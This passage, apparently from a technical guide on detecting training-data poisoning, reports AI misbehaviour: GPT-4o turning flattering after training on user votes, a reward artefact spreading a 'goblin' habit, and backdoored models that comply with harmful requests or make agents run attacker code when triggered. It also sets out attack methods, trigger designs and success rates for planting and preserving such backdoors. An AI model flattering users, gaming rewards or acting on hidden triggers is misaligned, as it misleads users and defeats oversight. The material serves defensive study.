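About 0.13 per cent of attempts would succeed. The filters weren't recognising poison; they reject most pages of this kind whether or not anyone has tampered with them. They passed 5.5 per cent of the pages with poisoned comments and 7.2 per cent of the same kind of page with its original comments, a difference the researchers didn't consider significant.

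Removing duplicates made no difference. The researchers' program compared whole documents, so it didn't count two different news articles as duplicates when the same comment appeared under both. A program that looked for repeated paragraphs might catch more of these comments.

When a model rewrote the text, gibberish and repeated instructions disappeared, but about two-thirds of the false or biased claims survived, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. A developer who rewrites web text would therefore probably remove the kind of document Souly and colleagues used, but might well keep false claims about vaccines.

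At a success rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker would need to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could manage that. Their estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. They counted every page with a recognised comment section as open, although moderators and spam filters would remove some comments. Their comments were also readable questions and answers of about 37 words, whereas the 250 documents in the earlier experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, much of it gibberish, so 250 short comments might not have the same effect.

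The choice of website also matters. The researchers found that poisoned adverts wouldn't work, because the crawler doesn't save their text. A supplier who delivers finished training examples directly to the developer faces none of these obstacles.

### Does it survive later training?

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the training that turns a language model into a chatbot also removes the effects of poisoned data. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean example conversations and on people's choices between pairs of replies.

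| What the attacker wanted | Trigger needed? | Result after clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish instead of an answer | Yes | Up to 100% of replies were gibberish |
| Repetition of a private prompt | Yes | It worked, and better in larger models |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase |
| Preference for a product or a false fact | No | A consistent bias remained |

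Three of the four attacks survived. The researchers tried lower poison rates only for the gibberish attack, which still worked at 0.001 per cent. Without the trigger, these models produced no more gibberish than clean ones. The attack on safety training failed, although the trigger often made those models produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models, which had received only about 5 per cent of a full training run, may not have been capable enough to learn this attack.

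The German backdoor almost disappeared under later training, while the gibberish backdoor survived, probably in large part because of what the clean examples contained. The examples used against the German backdoor directly contradicted what the attacker had planted. Later training on the model with the gibberish backdoor used ordinary conversations, which contain neither the trigger nor gibberish, so they would do little to change the model's response to the trigger.

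In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a more dangerous backdoor can also survive. They trained models from scratch with 0.1 per cent poison and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program the attacker chose. One version used a rare string of symbols as the trigger, and the other used any folder path containing a certain company's name, which could easily come up in that company's work.

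All later training was clean and included reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The researchers then gave the agents each request 32 times and counted how often at least one attempt produced the attacker's command.

| Adjustable values | Folder path as trigger | Rare symbols as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

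A single attempt would succeed less often than these figures suggest, but an agent in daily use makes many attempts. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents never produced the command. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one.

Clean training helped the backdoor appear. Right after the models had learned from web text, the trigger rarely worked because they didn't yet know the format in which an agent receives requests. The clean examples taught them this format, and the attack rate rose. A developer who tried the trigger before the clean training could have concluded that the model was safe.

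Researchers disagree about whether larger models resist poison better after tuning. In the agent experiment, the attack succeeded more often on larger models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted a preference for one company over a competitor. After fine-tuning, their smallest model, with 65 million adjustable values, kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. That preference had no trigger, so clean examples of balanced answers may have weakened it more easily than they would a backdoor. None of the models these teams trained from scratch had more than 13 billion adjustable values, so what happens in the largest commercial models remains uncertain.

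### A drop and a steady score as evidence

As an invented example, suppose a developer could buy any of 1,000 datasets, 50 of which are poisoned. In ten of the 50, the attacker wanted to cause general damage or was careless, so a model trained on the data scores visibly lower. The other 40 leave the score unchanged. Among the 950 clean datasets, 19 produce a drop that the developer can't explain.

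| | Unexplained drop | Steady score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Clean | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 29 | 971 | 1,000 |

Before testing, the chance that a dataset is poisoned is 5 per cent. It rises to 10 in 29, or about 34 per cent, after an unexplained drop, and falls to 40 in 971, or about 4.1 per cent, after a steady score. The steady score barely changes the estimate, while the drop makes poisoning about seven times as likely as before, though still less likely than an innocent cause.

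In general, let p be the chance of poisoning before the test, s the share of poisoned datasets that cause a visible drop, and f the share of clean datasets that cause an unexplained one. Then:

chance of poisoning after a steady score = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If s and f are both small, this is close to p, so the developer has learned almost nothing from the test. The calculation for a drop uses s and f in place of 1 − s and 1 − f, and the result depends mainly on how much larger s is than f. If 190 of the 950 clean datasets produced unexplained drops instead of 19, the chance of poisoning after a drop would be 10 in 200, the same 5 per cent as before the test.

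A steady score is much better evidence against availability poisoning, which aims to cause general damage. If all 50 attackers had wanted this and 45 had succeeded, a steady score would reduce the chance of poisoning from 5 per cent to 5 in 936, or about 0.5 per cent. This applies only to abilities that the test covers.

Nobody knows the real value of s. Researchers design most of these attacks to leave ordinary performance unchanged, so their experiments show that hidden poisoning is possible, not how common it is. Known cases can't be used to estimate s either, because victims are more likely to discover attacks that cause visible damage.

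Comparing scores can even suggest that the wrong model was poisoned. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion adjustable values, on 1,000 examples each. One set was clean, and the other included 100 examples that taught the model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. They tested both copies on 100 questions from each of three standard tests.

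| Test | Before fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76% | 58% | 69% |

Both versions did worse than the original, partly because neither training set contained multiple-choice questions and the models no longer reliably answered with a letter. The poisoned version did better than the clean one on all three tests, possibly because its training data was more varied. It also complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests when the trigger was present. A developer who chose between these two by their scores would therefore have released the one with the backdoor. The researchers tested only one model of each kind, so the size of the gap in scores may not be typical.

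## How must performance be measured for a drop to show?

The spam-filter company bought its test emails together with its training emails, so anyone who could corrupt one set of labels could corrupt the other. Wrong test labels can hide damage to a model or make an undamaged model appear to perform badly.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Suppose a model sorts inputs into two classes with a true accuracy of a, and somebody has flipped a share e of the test labels at random. The model gets credit when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong:

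measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If the model's true accuracy a is 95 per cent and the share of flipped test labels e is 10 per cent, the measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. The developers see a nine-point drop although nothing is wrong with the model. Wrong test labels also shrink real changes, because a true fall of d points appears as (1 − 2e) × d points. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, a five-point fall looks like a four-point one.

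The formula assumes that the flips are independent of the model's mistakes, which is false if the same person made the same changes to the training labels. In the company's test set, about 60 of the 2,000 emails are spam about invoices. Suppose the supplier's worker relabelled 45 of them "legitimate", which is three-quarters, as in the training set. A sound filter catches 57 of the 60. A filter trained on the worker's labels lets all 60 through and treats other mail as the sound filter does.

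| Filter | Right answers by the true labels | Right answers by the supplier's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct labels | 1,956 (97.8%) | 1,915 (95.8%) |
| Trained on the worker's labels | 1,899 (95.0%) | 1,944 (97.2%) |

The poisoned filter scores better against the supplier's labels, because 45 of its mistakes count as correct. If the company later corrected its training labels but kept the old test set, measured accuracy would fall, and someone might reverse the correction.

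### Errors in well-known test sets

Honest mistakes can have the same effect. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used datasets for wrong test labels. They used a program to flag labels to which a trained model gave a low probability. Five paid online workers then reviewed each flagged example, or only a sample of them for the largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, about half of the flagged labels they checked were wrong.

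| Test set | Contents | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 0.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | Everyday subjects | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |

The average error rate across all ten test sets was at least 3.3 per cent. Experts also checked 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the program had not flagged, and found problems with 16 per cent of the labels. That would put the error rate for the whole ImageNet test set closer to 20 per cent. But in more than half of the problem cases, the picture fitted both its own label and another one, so many of the labels were incomplete rather than wrong.

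Correcting the test labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled pictures alone. On those pictures, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had reproduced more of the systematic errors. Northcutt and colleagues couldn't say whether the models had learned these errors from the training data or whether designers had gradually tuned the models to the faulty test. In either case, a developer can't assume that a more capable model will expose a supplier's mistakes, since it may be better at copying them.

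### Building a trusted reference set

The remedy is to measure performance on a trusted reference set, which is a held-out test set whose data and labels come from a source independent of the training suppliers. The spam-filter company could ask its staff to label 2,000 of their own emails. At 15 seconds an email, that takes a little over eight hours, or about 17 hours in total if two people label each one separately and discuss their disagreements.

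*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) objects to defences that rely on trusted data, because such data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and a developer who had plenty of it could train on it and ignore the supplier. This objection is stronger against training on trusted data than against testing with it, since a few thousand examples can be enough to test a model that needed millions for training.

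The paper also warns that attackers may compromise the trusted data, for instance with clean-label poisoning that a human checker doesn't notice. The company should therefore collect the emails itself, store them where the supplier and most of the company's staff can't edit them, and record a hash of the file so that it can detect any change. It also shouldn't use the same chatbot to label both the training emails and the reference emails, because the two sets would share the chatbot's mistakes.

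A reference set also becomes less reliable over time. If developers keep choosing whichever version of a filter scores best on it, they gradually fit the filter to those 2,000 emails. Spam also changes, so the set stops resembling current mail. The company could keep one part of the set fixed, so that this year's score is comparable with last year's, and add new mail to a second part every month.

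### How much a score moves by chance

Even with perfect labels, a score depends on which cases happen to be in the test. For a model with accuracy a and a test of n unrelated cases, the usual size of this chance variation, called the standard error, is

√(a(1 − a) / n)

If a model's true accuracy is 95 per cent, the standard error of its score on 10,000 test cases is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. A score normally lands within two standard errors of the true value, so a score between about 94.6 and 95.4 per cent is unremarkable. With 500 cases, the standard error is about 1 percentage point. A team needs four times as many cases to halve the standard error.

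### Testing slices separately

A large test can make serious damage look minor. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 test emails are about invoices, and accuracy on them falls from 95 to 45 per cent. The filter makes 100 more mistakes, which lowers the overall score by 1 point. That is more than chance would normally produce on a test this large, but a manager might well accept it as a slight general decline. If the invoice emails are treated as a slice, meaning a subset of cases with its own score, the fall is 50 points, far more than the standard error of about 1.5 points for a slice of 200.

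However, checking many slices produces false alarms. If each of 100 slices has a 5 per cent chance of looking bad by accident, about five will do so in each check. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5 per cent, the team has to reduce the chance for each slice to 0.05 per cent. Under this stricter rule, a slice of 200 emails that normally contains about 10 mistakes would raise an alarm at 22. The poisoned invoice slice would contain 110, so the rule would still detect damage this severe.

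The team also has to choose the slices before it knows what an attacker wants. Obvious choices are each class, each large customer, each language, and subjects where a mistake would do serious harm. A backdoor won't show up in the results if no slice contains its trigger.

Some attacks target too few files to show up in the score for any slice of the test data. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied malware detectors that learn from antivirus products' verdicts. They altered files so that the antivirus products labelled them wrongly, then trained eight detectors on data that included those files. Their targets were 60 particular programs, half malicious and half harmless. On average, the detectors misclassified 92 per cent of the targets, but their general performance hardly changed. Their F1 score, which combines the share of malicious files a detector catches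 with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell on average by at most 0.15 points.

The researchers poisoned the training data themselves and only approximated a real service that combines verdicts, so the experiment doesn't establish how often such an attack would succeed in practice. But a drop of 0.15 points would be hard to distinguish from chance even on 10,000 files. A detector's developers could partly protect themselves by keeping a list of programs it must never block, such as common printer installers, and testing the detector on all of them before each release. This would expose an attack on a listed program, but it wouldn't help with malware the developers had never seen.

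### Comparing two models on the same cases

Developers can detect smaller changes by testing the old and new models on the same cases and looking only at those where one is right and the other wrong. Suppose the old filter classifies 9,500 of 10,000 emails correctly and the new one 9,460. If each had been tested on its own random sample, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 percentage points, and a fall of 0.4 points would be weak evidence of a real decline.

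But the two filters took the same test. Suppose they differ on only 100 emails, of which the old filter gets 70 right and the new one 30. If neither were better, the 100 emails should divide roughly like coin tosses. The test compares the gap with its usual size:

z = (70 − 30) / √(70 + 30) = 4

A z above 2 is already unusual, and a fair coin gives 70 or more heads in 100 tosses only about once in 25,000 tries. This calculation is called McNemar's test. It detects a drop best when the models mostly agree. If they had differed on 900 emails, split 470 to 430, z would be 40 / √900, or 1.3, and the same drop of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance.

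The test also gives the team 70 particular emails to read. If 50 of them mention invoices, the team has found its slice.

Even if a test clearly shows that the new filter is worse on this kind of mail, the new data may not be the cause. Many models start training from random values, so two models trained on identical data also differ somewhat. To test whether the data matters, a team can train several copies on the old data and several on the new, then check whether the two groups differ more from each other than the copies within each group do.

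### Alarms for a system in use

Tests before release can't show how a system performs afterwards. Marshall and colleagues tell Microsoft's reviewers to ask how a team would know that a system's outputs were wrong if nobody reported errors. Complaints are a poor measure because people report only the mistakes they notice, and spammers can send false reports.

The spam-filter company could instead check a random 100 emails a day by hand. Some results would be late, because finding out whether a doubtful invoice is genuine may take two weeks. The number of mistakes in a daily sample of 100 also varies a lot by chance. If the filter normally makes five mistakes per 100, a single day with eight or nine is weak evidence of a drop in performance, but a week of such days is strong evidence.

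A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up these small excesses. Suppose the company wants to notice a rise from five mistakes a day to nine. It chooses the halfway point, seven, and updates a running total for each day's sample:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + mistakes − 7)

Good days lower the total, but never below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later drop in performance. In this example, the company raises an alarm when the total passes 8.

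| Day | Mistakes in 100 emails | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 7 | 11 | 10 (alarm) |

A rule that required a single day with 12 mistakes would have missed this. The company can test different limits on its past records. A higher limit produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect real trouble.

Because the true answers arrive two weeks late, the alarm about day 7 comes on day 21. In the meantime, the company can watch things that don't require true answers, such as the share of mail that the filter blocks. NCSC also suggests combining a model with fixed rules outside it. If one rule listed the addresses of the company's regular business partners, the company could see the same day how many of their messages the filter had blocked. These early signals can also change for innocent reasons, such as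 a partner sending a newsletter.

### Refusing data that makes a model worse

Developers can also measure a drop on purpose, before they accept new data. Nelson and colleagues, whose long lists of words had ruined a spam filter, proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). For a whole batch of data from a supplier, it works like this:

1. Train a model on data the developer already trusts.
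2. Train a second model, with the same settings, on the trusted data plus the new batch.
3. Test both on a trusted reference set that neither model has seen.
4. Refuse the batch if the second model is worse by more than a fixed limit.

The developer can set the limit by running the same procedure on batches known to be clean and seeing how far accuracy moves by chance.

Nelson and colleagues tested one email at a time. They drew 20 training emails and 50 test emails from the filter's existing mail, trained the filter with and without the suspect email, and averaged the change over five draws. They kept the training set small so that a single email could have a visible effect. Adding any of the attack emails made the filter deliver at least 6.8 fewer legitimate test emails on average, while the drop for ordinary spam emails was at most 4.4. A limit between those numbers caught every attack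 email and rejected none of the 120 ordinary ones. The researchers called these results preliminary, and they tested only variants of one crude attack.

#### What it costs

The method needs at least one extra training run for each thing it checks. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) estimates that checking one set of pictures would require training more than 50,000 models for each limit the developer wants to try. At one minute per model, that would take about five weeks. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) also calls the method inefficient, and notes that its designers never specified how to choose the small training sets, although the choice affects how much poison it finds.

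Testing 50 batches of 1,000 pictures would take only about 50 training runs, but a few poisoned pictures in a batch may have too little effect to measure. The developer of a large language model usually can't do even one extra training run from scratch, so they would have to use a much smaller model or test only the fine-tuning data.

#### What it misses

RONI can detect only damage that appears in the test. Nelson and colleagues also tried a focused attack, in which a dishonest contractor sends spam containing the names of a rival and its products so that the filter will block the rival's bid. RONI could not distinguish these emails from ordinary spam, because the bid was not among the test emails. Marshall and colleagues nevertheless list RONI among the defences against targeted poisoning.

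*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* describes a more careful targeted attack, where the attacker discards any poisoned example that would noticeably harm general performance. Against a detector of malicious Android apps, RONI found none of the poisoned examples in the 97 successful attacks for which it finished running. A variant that measured the effect on the attacker's target corrected 15 per cent of those attacks, but a developer has to know the target to use it. The researchers assumed that no clean test data was available. A trusted reference set might have improved these results, but the basic problem would have remained because the attacker had chosen examples that each had little effect.

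Poisoned data can also pass if the company tests it in small batches. Suppose the spam-filter company has 800 trusted emails, of which 30 contain "invoice" and 24 of those are labelled spam. It checks the supplier's 8,000 emails in 16 batches of 500, each with about 19 emails containing the word, about four of them still labelled spam. Adding one batch to the trusted emails brings the total to 28 out of 49, or 57 per cent, so the filter still treats "invoice" as a sign of spam and the batch passes. After the company has accepted all 16, the total is 84 out of 330, or 25 per cent. That is slightly below the share of all the emails labelled spam, so the filter no longer treats the word as a sign of spam and fake invoices get through. The company would notice if it also compared the final filter with the one trained only on trusted emails, and measured performance on invoices separately.

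The opposite mistake is to refuse good data. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) reports a test of RONI in federated learning, where many participants train one model together and each keeps its own data. RONI gave negative scores to all five attackers but also to nine of the ten honest participants, whose data differed from the mixed set of digits used for testing. Similarly, a supplier's Spanish emails might slightly lower a filter's score on an all-English reference set. Before refusing such a batch, the company should add some Spanish emails labelled by its own staff to the reference set.

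### Measuring language models

A chatbot's reply to an open question is rarely just right or wrong, so developers can't rely on a single accuracy score. They can start with a fixed set of tasks that have checkable answers, such as maths problems or programs that must pass tests. Every version of the model should get the same questions, instructions, settings and marking program.

A change in the test can look like a change in the model. Souly and colleagues found that rerunning a test on the same model can change its score by more than their backdoor seemed to. A team should therefore rerun the test on the old model instead of reusing its old score. It should also count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, since a model that has stopped answering with a letter may still be able to pick the right option.

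A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so developers often ask it several times, as Hu and colleagues did with their agents. This reduces chance variation in the answers but doesn't make up for having too few questions. To compare two versions, developers can calculate the difference between their success rates on each question. If these differences have a standard deviation of s over n questions, the standard error of their average is s / √n. For example, if s is 30 percentage points and n is 500, the standard error is about 1.3 points. Some of the questions should also be private, because a model may have seen published ones, with their answers, during training.

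Another measure is the model's loss on trusted text, which rises when the model predicts the text less well. This loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a rise from 2.00 to 2.02 raises perplexity by about 2 per cent. Developers can detect quite small changes because the loss is averaged over every token and nobody has to mark answers. The text has to be new to the model, or a low loss may only reflect memory.

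Loss, like accuracy, should be measured separately on each slice of the data, because a rise confined to text about vaccines would barely change the average. Loss doesn't measure whether a chatbot follows instructions or refuses dangerous requests. Training a model for conversation can raise its loss on ordinary text, so the team should compare versions at the same stage of training.

People have to read the replies to judge the qualities that neither method covers. They can compare the old and new versions' replies to the same requests, in random order and without knowing which version wrote which. If the versions are equally good, reviewers should prefer the new one in about 100 of 200 comparisons, give or take 14. If they prefer it in as few as 80, that would be good evidence of a decline.

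The reviewers should not be the people whose preferences trained the model, or the test and the training data would again come from the same source. They should also judge accuracy separately from how much they like a reply, since users' approval probably helped make GPT-4o overly flattering in 2025. Many developers now use another model to grade replies because it is faster and cheaper. That model can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, so people still need to check a random sample of its grades.

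## How can poisoning be told apart from other causes of a drop?

In guidance published in May 2025, the NSA and its partner agencies offered a simple rule for working out why a model has got worse. Slow changes in performance are more likely to come from data drift, while abrupt and dramatic changes are more likely to come from an attempt to compromise the model.

The agencies reason that drift usually begins with small losses, which grow if nobody updates the model. Attackers often want a large effect quickly, so they cause sudden changes in a model's inputs or outputs. A team can check in minutes whether a drop was gradual or sudden by looking at a graph of past scores. But this test only distinguishes drift from poisoning, and many other problems also cause sudden drops.

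### Sudden changes without an attacker

Some of the agencies' own examples of drift can happen overnight. One is a change of units in a model's input data, from miles to kilometres. Another is a company merger, after which employees open different files and a security system wrongly identifies them as intruders. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) gives the example of the coronavirus pandemic, when face-recognition systems suddenly had to recognise people in masks.

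How abrupt a drop looks also depends on how often a company releases new models. Suppose the spam filter's supplier gets a little more careless every month, and the company retrains its filter twice a year. Six months of bad labels then take effect at once, on release day. A poisoned batch would cause the same sudden drop. If the filter learned from new mail every night instead, both causes could produce a slow decline. Investigators can therefore learn more from what else changed when the drop began than from how steep it was.

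Automatic drift detectors can't establish whether poisoning caused a drop either. In *Online AutoML* (2026), researchers poisoned the training data of systems that detect attacks on internet-connected devices, and ran a standard drift detector on the systems' predictions. Only a very small share of the detector's alarms coincided with the poisoning. The paper warns against treating drift as conclusive proof of an attack.

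Attackers can also target the drift detector. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors that run beside them. A team therefore can't assume the classifier is sound just because the detector raises no alarm.

### Attackers who move slowly

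A patient attacker can make poisoning look like drift. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm when traffic departs from it. Normal traffic changes, so these detectors have to keep learning. In the paper's Boiling Frog attack, the attacker sends junk traffic along a route he wants to flood later, adding a little more each week. With each retraining, the detector learns to accept slightly heavier traffic as normal.

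For example, suppose a much simpler detector raises an alarm when a week's traffic is more than 20 per cent above the previous week's. Normal traffic is 100 units, and the attacker wants to double it. Doubling it in one week would set off the alarm. If he raises traffic by 10 per cent a week, it goes from 100 to 110, then 121, and reaches 214 in the eighth week without setting off the alarm.

Gradual poisoning can go unnoticed if a company compares each new model only with the last one. Suppose a spam-filter company rejects any version that scores more than 0.5 percentage points below the previous one. A supplier who corrupted a few more labels each month could lower accuracy by 0.3 points a month, or 3.6 points in a year, without exceeding the limit. The company would notice the decline if it also compared each version with one from a year earlier.

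Mistaking slow poisoning for drift can make the damage worse. The NSA and its partners recommend regular retraining on current data as a remedy for drift, but if someone is poisoning that data, each retraining trains the model on more poisoned examples.

### Running the old model again

For a more informative check, the team takes a saved copy of the last model that worked well, runs it again on the same trusted cases and compares the result with its earlier score. Poisoning new training data can't change a model that has already finished training, so if the old model's score has also fallen, the likely cause is a change in the test, the equipment or the saved file.

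If the old model's score has not changed, the team can test both models on the old trusted cases and on recent cases labelled by its own staff. The table uses invented accuracy figures for the spam filter. The last column is the new filter's accuracy in daily use, which the company measures by checking a sample of mail by hand.

| Cause | Old filter, old cases | New filter, old cases | Old filter, recent cases | New filter, recent cases | New filter in use |
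|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed test | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 97.8% |
| Data drift | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Bad training data, labels or recipe | 97.8% | 94.0% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Serving fault | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% |

A serving fault is a fault in the system that runs a finished model for users. It doesn't lower the test scores here because the company tests its filters on a separate machine.

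Newly poisoned training data would produce the third pattern, in which only the new filter gets worse. Honest labelling mistakes would produce it too, as would a change in the training recipe, meaning the program and settings that turn the data into a model. The check can rule out several causes, but it can't prove which of the remaining ones is responsible.

Comparing the old and new models can also mislead if the old one was already poisoned. If both spam filters contain the same backdoor and the spammer starts using the trigger phrase this month, both will do well on the old cases and badly on recent mail, which looks like drift. Someone would have to read the missed emails to notice that they share an odd phrase, then delete the phrase and see whether the filters' answers change.

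### What separates each cause from poisoning

| Cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Changed test | The old model's score changes too, and returns to normal with the old test program |
| Serving fault | The same model works properly on another machine |
| Broken upstream field | One part of the input changes for nearly every case, and repairing it restores performance |
| Data drift | Old and new models both do well on old cases and badly on recent ones |
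| Changed training recipe | The new recipe lowers the score even with the old data |
| Honest label noise | Wrong labels follow difficult cases or a confusing instruction |

An upstream field is a piece of information that another system supplies to the model, such as the distance to a customer. If that system switches from miles to kilometres, every recorded distance rises by 61 per cent. Few attackers would want such a uniform change, and the team can test whether the switch caused the drop by converting the numbers back. If a faulty field also got into the training data, the team would have to repair it there and retrain the model.

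Drift is harder to recognise when the inputs look the same as before. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out that the right answers can change while the observed data doesn't. For example, the word "invoice" might appear in the same share of emails as last year, but more of those emails might be genuine because a large customer now sends its invoices by email instead of post. A program that only counted words would miss this change, so the company needs recent emails with trustworthy labels to detect it.

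#### New data or a new recipe

Developers often change the data and the training recipe at the same time. To separate their effects, a team can train models on all four combinations. In this invented example, each figure is the average accuracy of several training runs on the trusted reference set:

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| New data | 95.1% | 95.0% |

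The new data lowers the score by 2.7 points with either recipe, while the new recipe lowers it by only 0.1 points, which could be chance. The team should therefore investigate the data. If only the combination had scored badly, neither change would have been harmful on its own, and a team that tested one change at a time would have missed the problem.

#### Honest mistakes in the labels

Honest label noise is the hardest cause to rule out, but the pattern of errors helps somewhat. Tired annotators tend to mislabel difficult emails, and in both directions, while a poisoner usually needs one particular mistake repeated many times.

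The supplier's worker mislabelled 180 of the 240 spam emails about invoices, which is far too many for ordinary carelessness, but a misunderstanding could explain it. The supplier might have told its annotators to accept any message that names a registered business, in which case everyone who followed the instruction would have made the same mistakes. If the worker's colleagues labelled similar emails correctly, deliberate tampering would be more likely, although one person can also misread an instruction.

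### Declines that turned out to be innocent

Several AI companies have published postmortems explaining what went wrong and how they found the cause. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about worse answers, and the complaints rose sharply on 29 August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the systems that ran the models, whereas the agencies' rule would have pointed to an attacker.

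From 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic divided work among its servers unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour two days later. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes removed the most probable next word from the model's choices.

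Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The early effect was also small. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the success rate would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points in early August.

But the failures varied by platform, which is a good reason to suspect a serving fault. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. Poisoned training data would have damaged the model itself, so every service running it would have had the same problem.

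#### The flattering update

The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too flattering is a closer match for poisoning because the fault came from training. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday, the company could see that the model's behavior was a problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, whose replies were more balanced. A team would also expect poisoned training data to cause a sudden decline in the new model but not the old one.

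OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes in training, including the new signal based on users' votes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company had already admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

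User feedback also helped the update pass its tests. Before the full release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and examined measures that included their votes. A model that had learned to win votes would probably do well on this test. The results of OpenAI's other tests were generally good too, but none of its release tests specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

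Honest votes are still by far the most likely explanation, since OpenAI had just given users' feedback more influence. But the company called its explanation an early assessment and didn't mention checking whether a small group of accounts had cast an unusually large share of the votes. Such a check would help distinguish a general preference for flattery from a campaign to manipulate the model.

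#### Cases from 2026

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes to the product:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The model did less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
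| A new instruction told the model to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together the changes looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic quickly confirmed that the service developers use to connect directly to its models was unaffected, which made a fault in the models unlikely. It then tested the written instructions by removing one line at a time. On one test, the limit on message length had lowered performance by 3 per cent, although no decline had appeared in several weeks of earlier testing.

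Not everyone trusted Anthropic's explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that some users accused the company of having pretended nothing was wrong. Customers can't easily check such an explanation because they don't have the company's old versions and internal records.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's replies, and its use kept growing in later models. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the main clue was where the word appeared. Replies written in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 per cent of all replies but contained 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in the others.

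OpenAI found that a reward meant to encourage this personality had favoured replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Developers had then reused some of the models' replies as training examples, which probably helped the habit spread to other personalities. The cause was in the training, although a gradual change like this would suggest drift under the agencies' rule. Like poisoned data, the training examples contained an unwanted pattern that produced a particular behaviour, but nobody had put it there on purpose.

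#### A search that found no single cause

Sometimes an investigation finds no clear explanation. In autumn 2025, users complained about Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the company made all its employees use the same version as customers, removed more than 60 optional settings, and compared performance across different hardware and software versions. Engineers also compared the exact text reaching the model over several months and found two extra line breaks, which were harmless.

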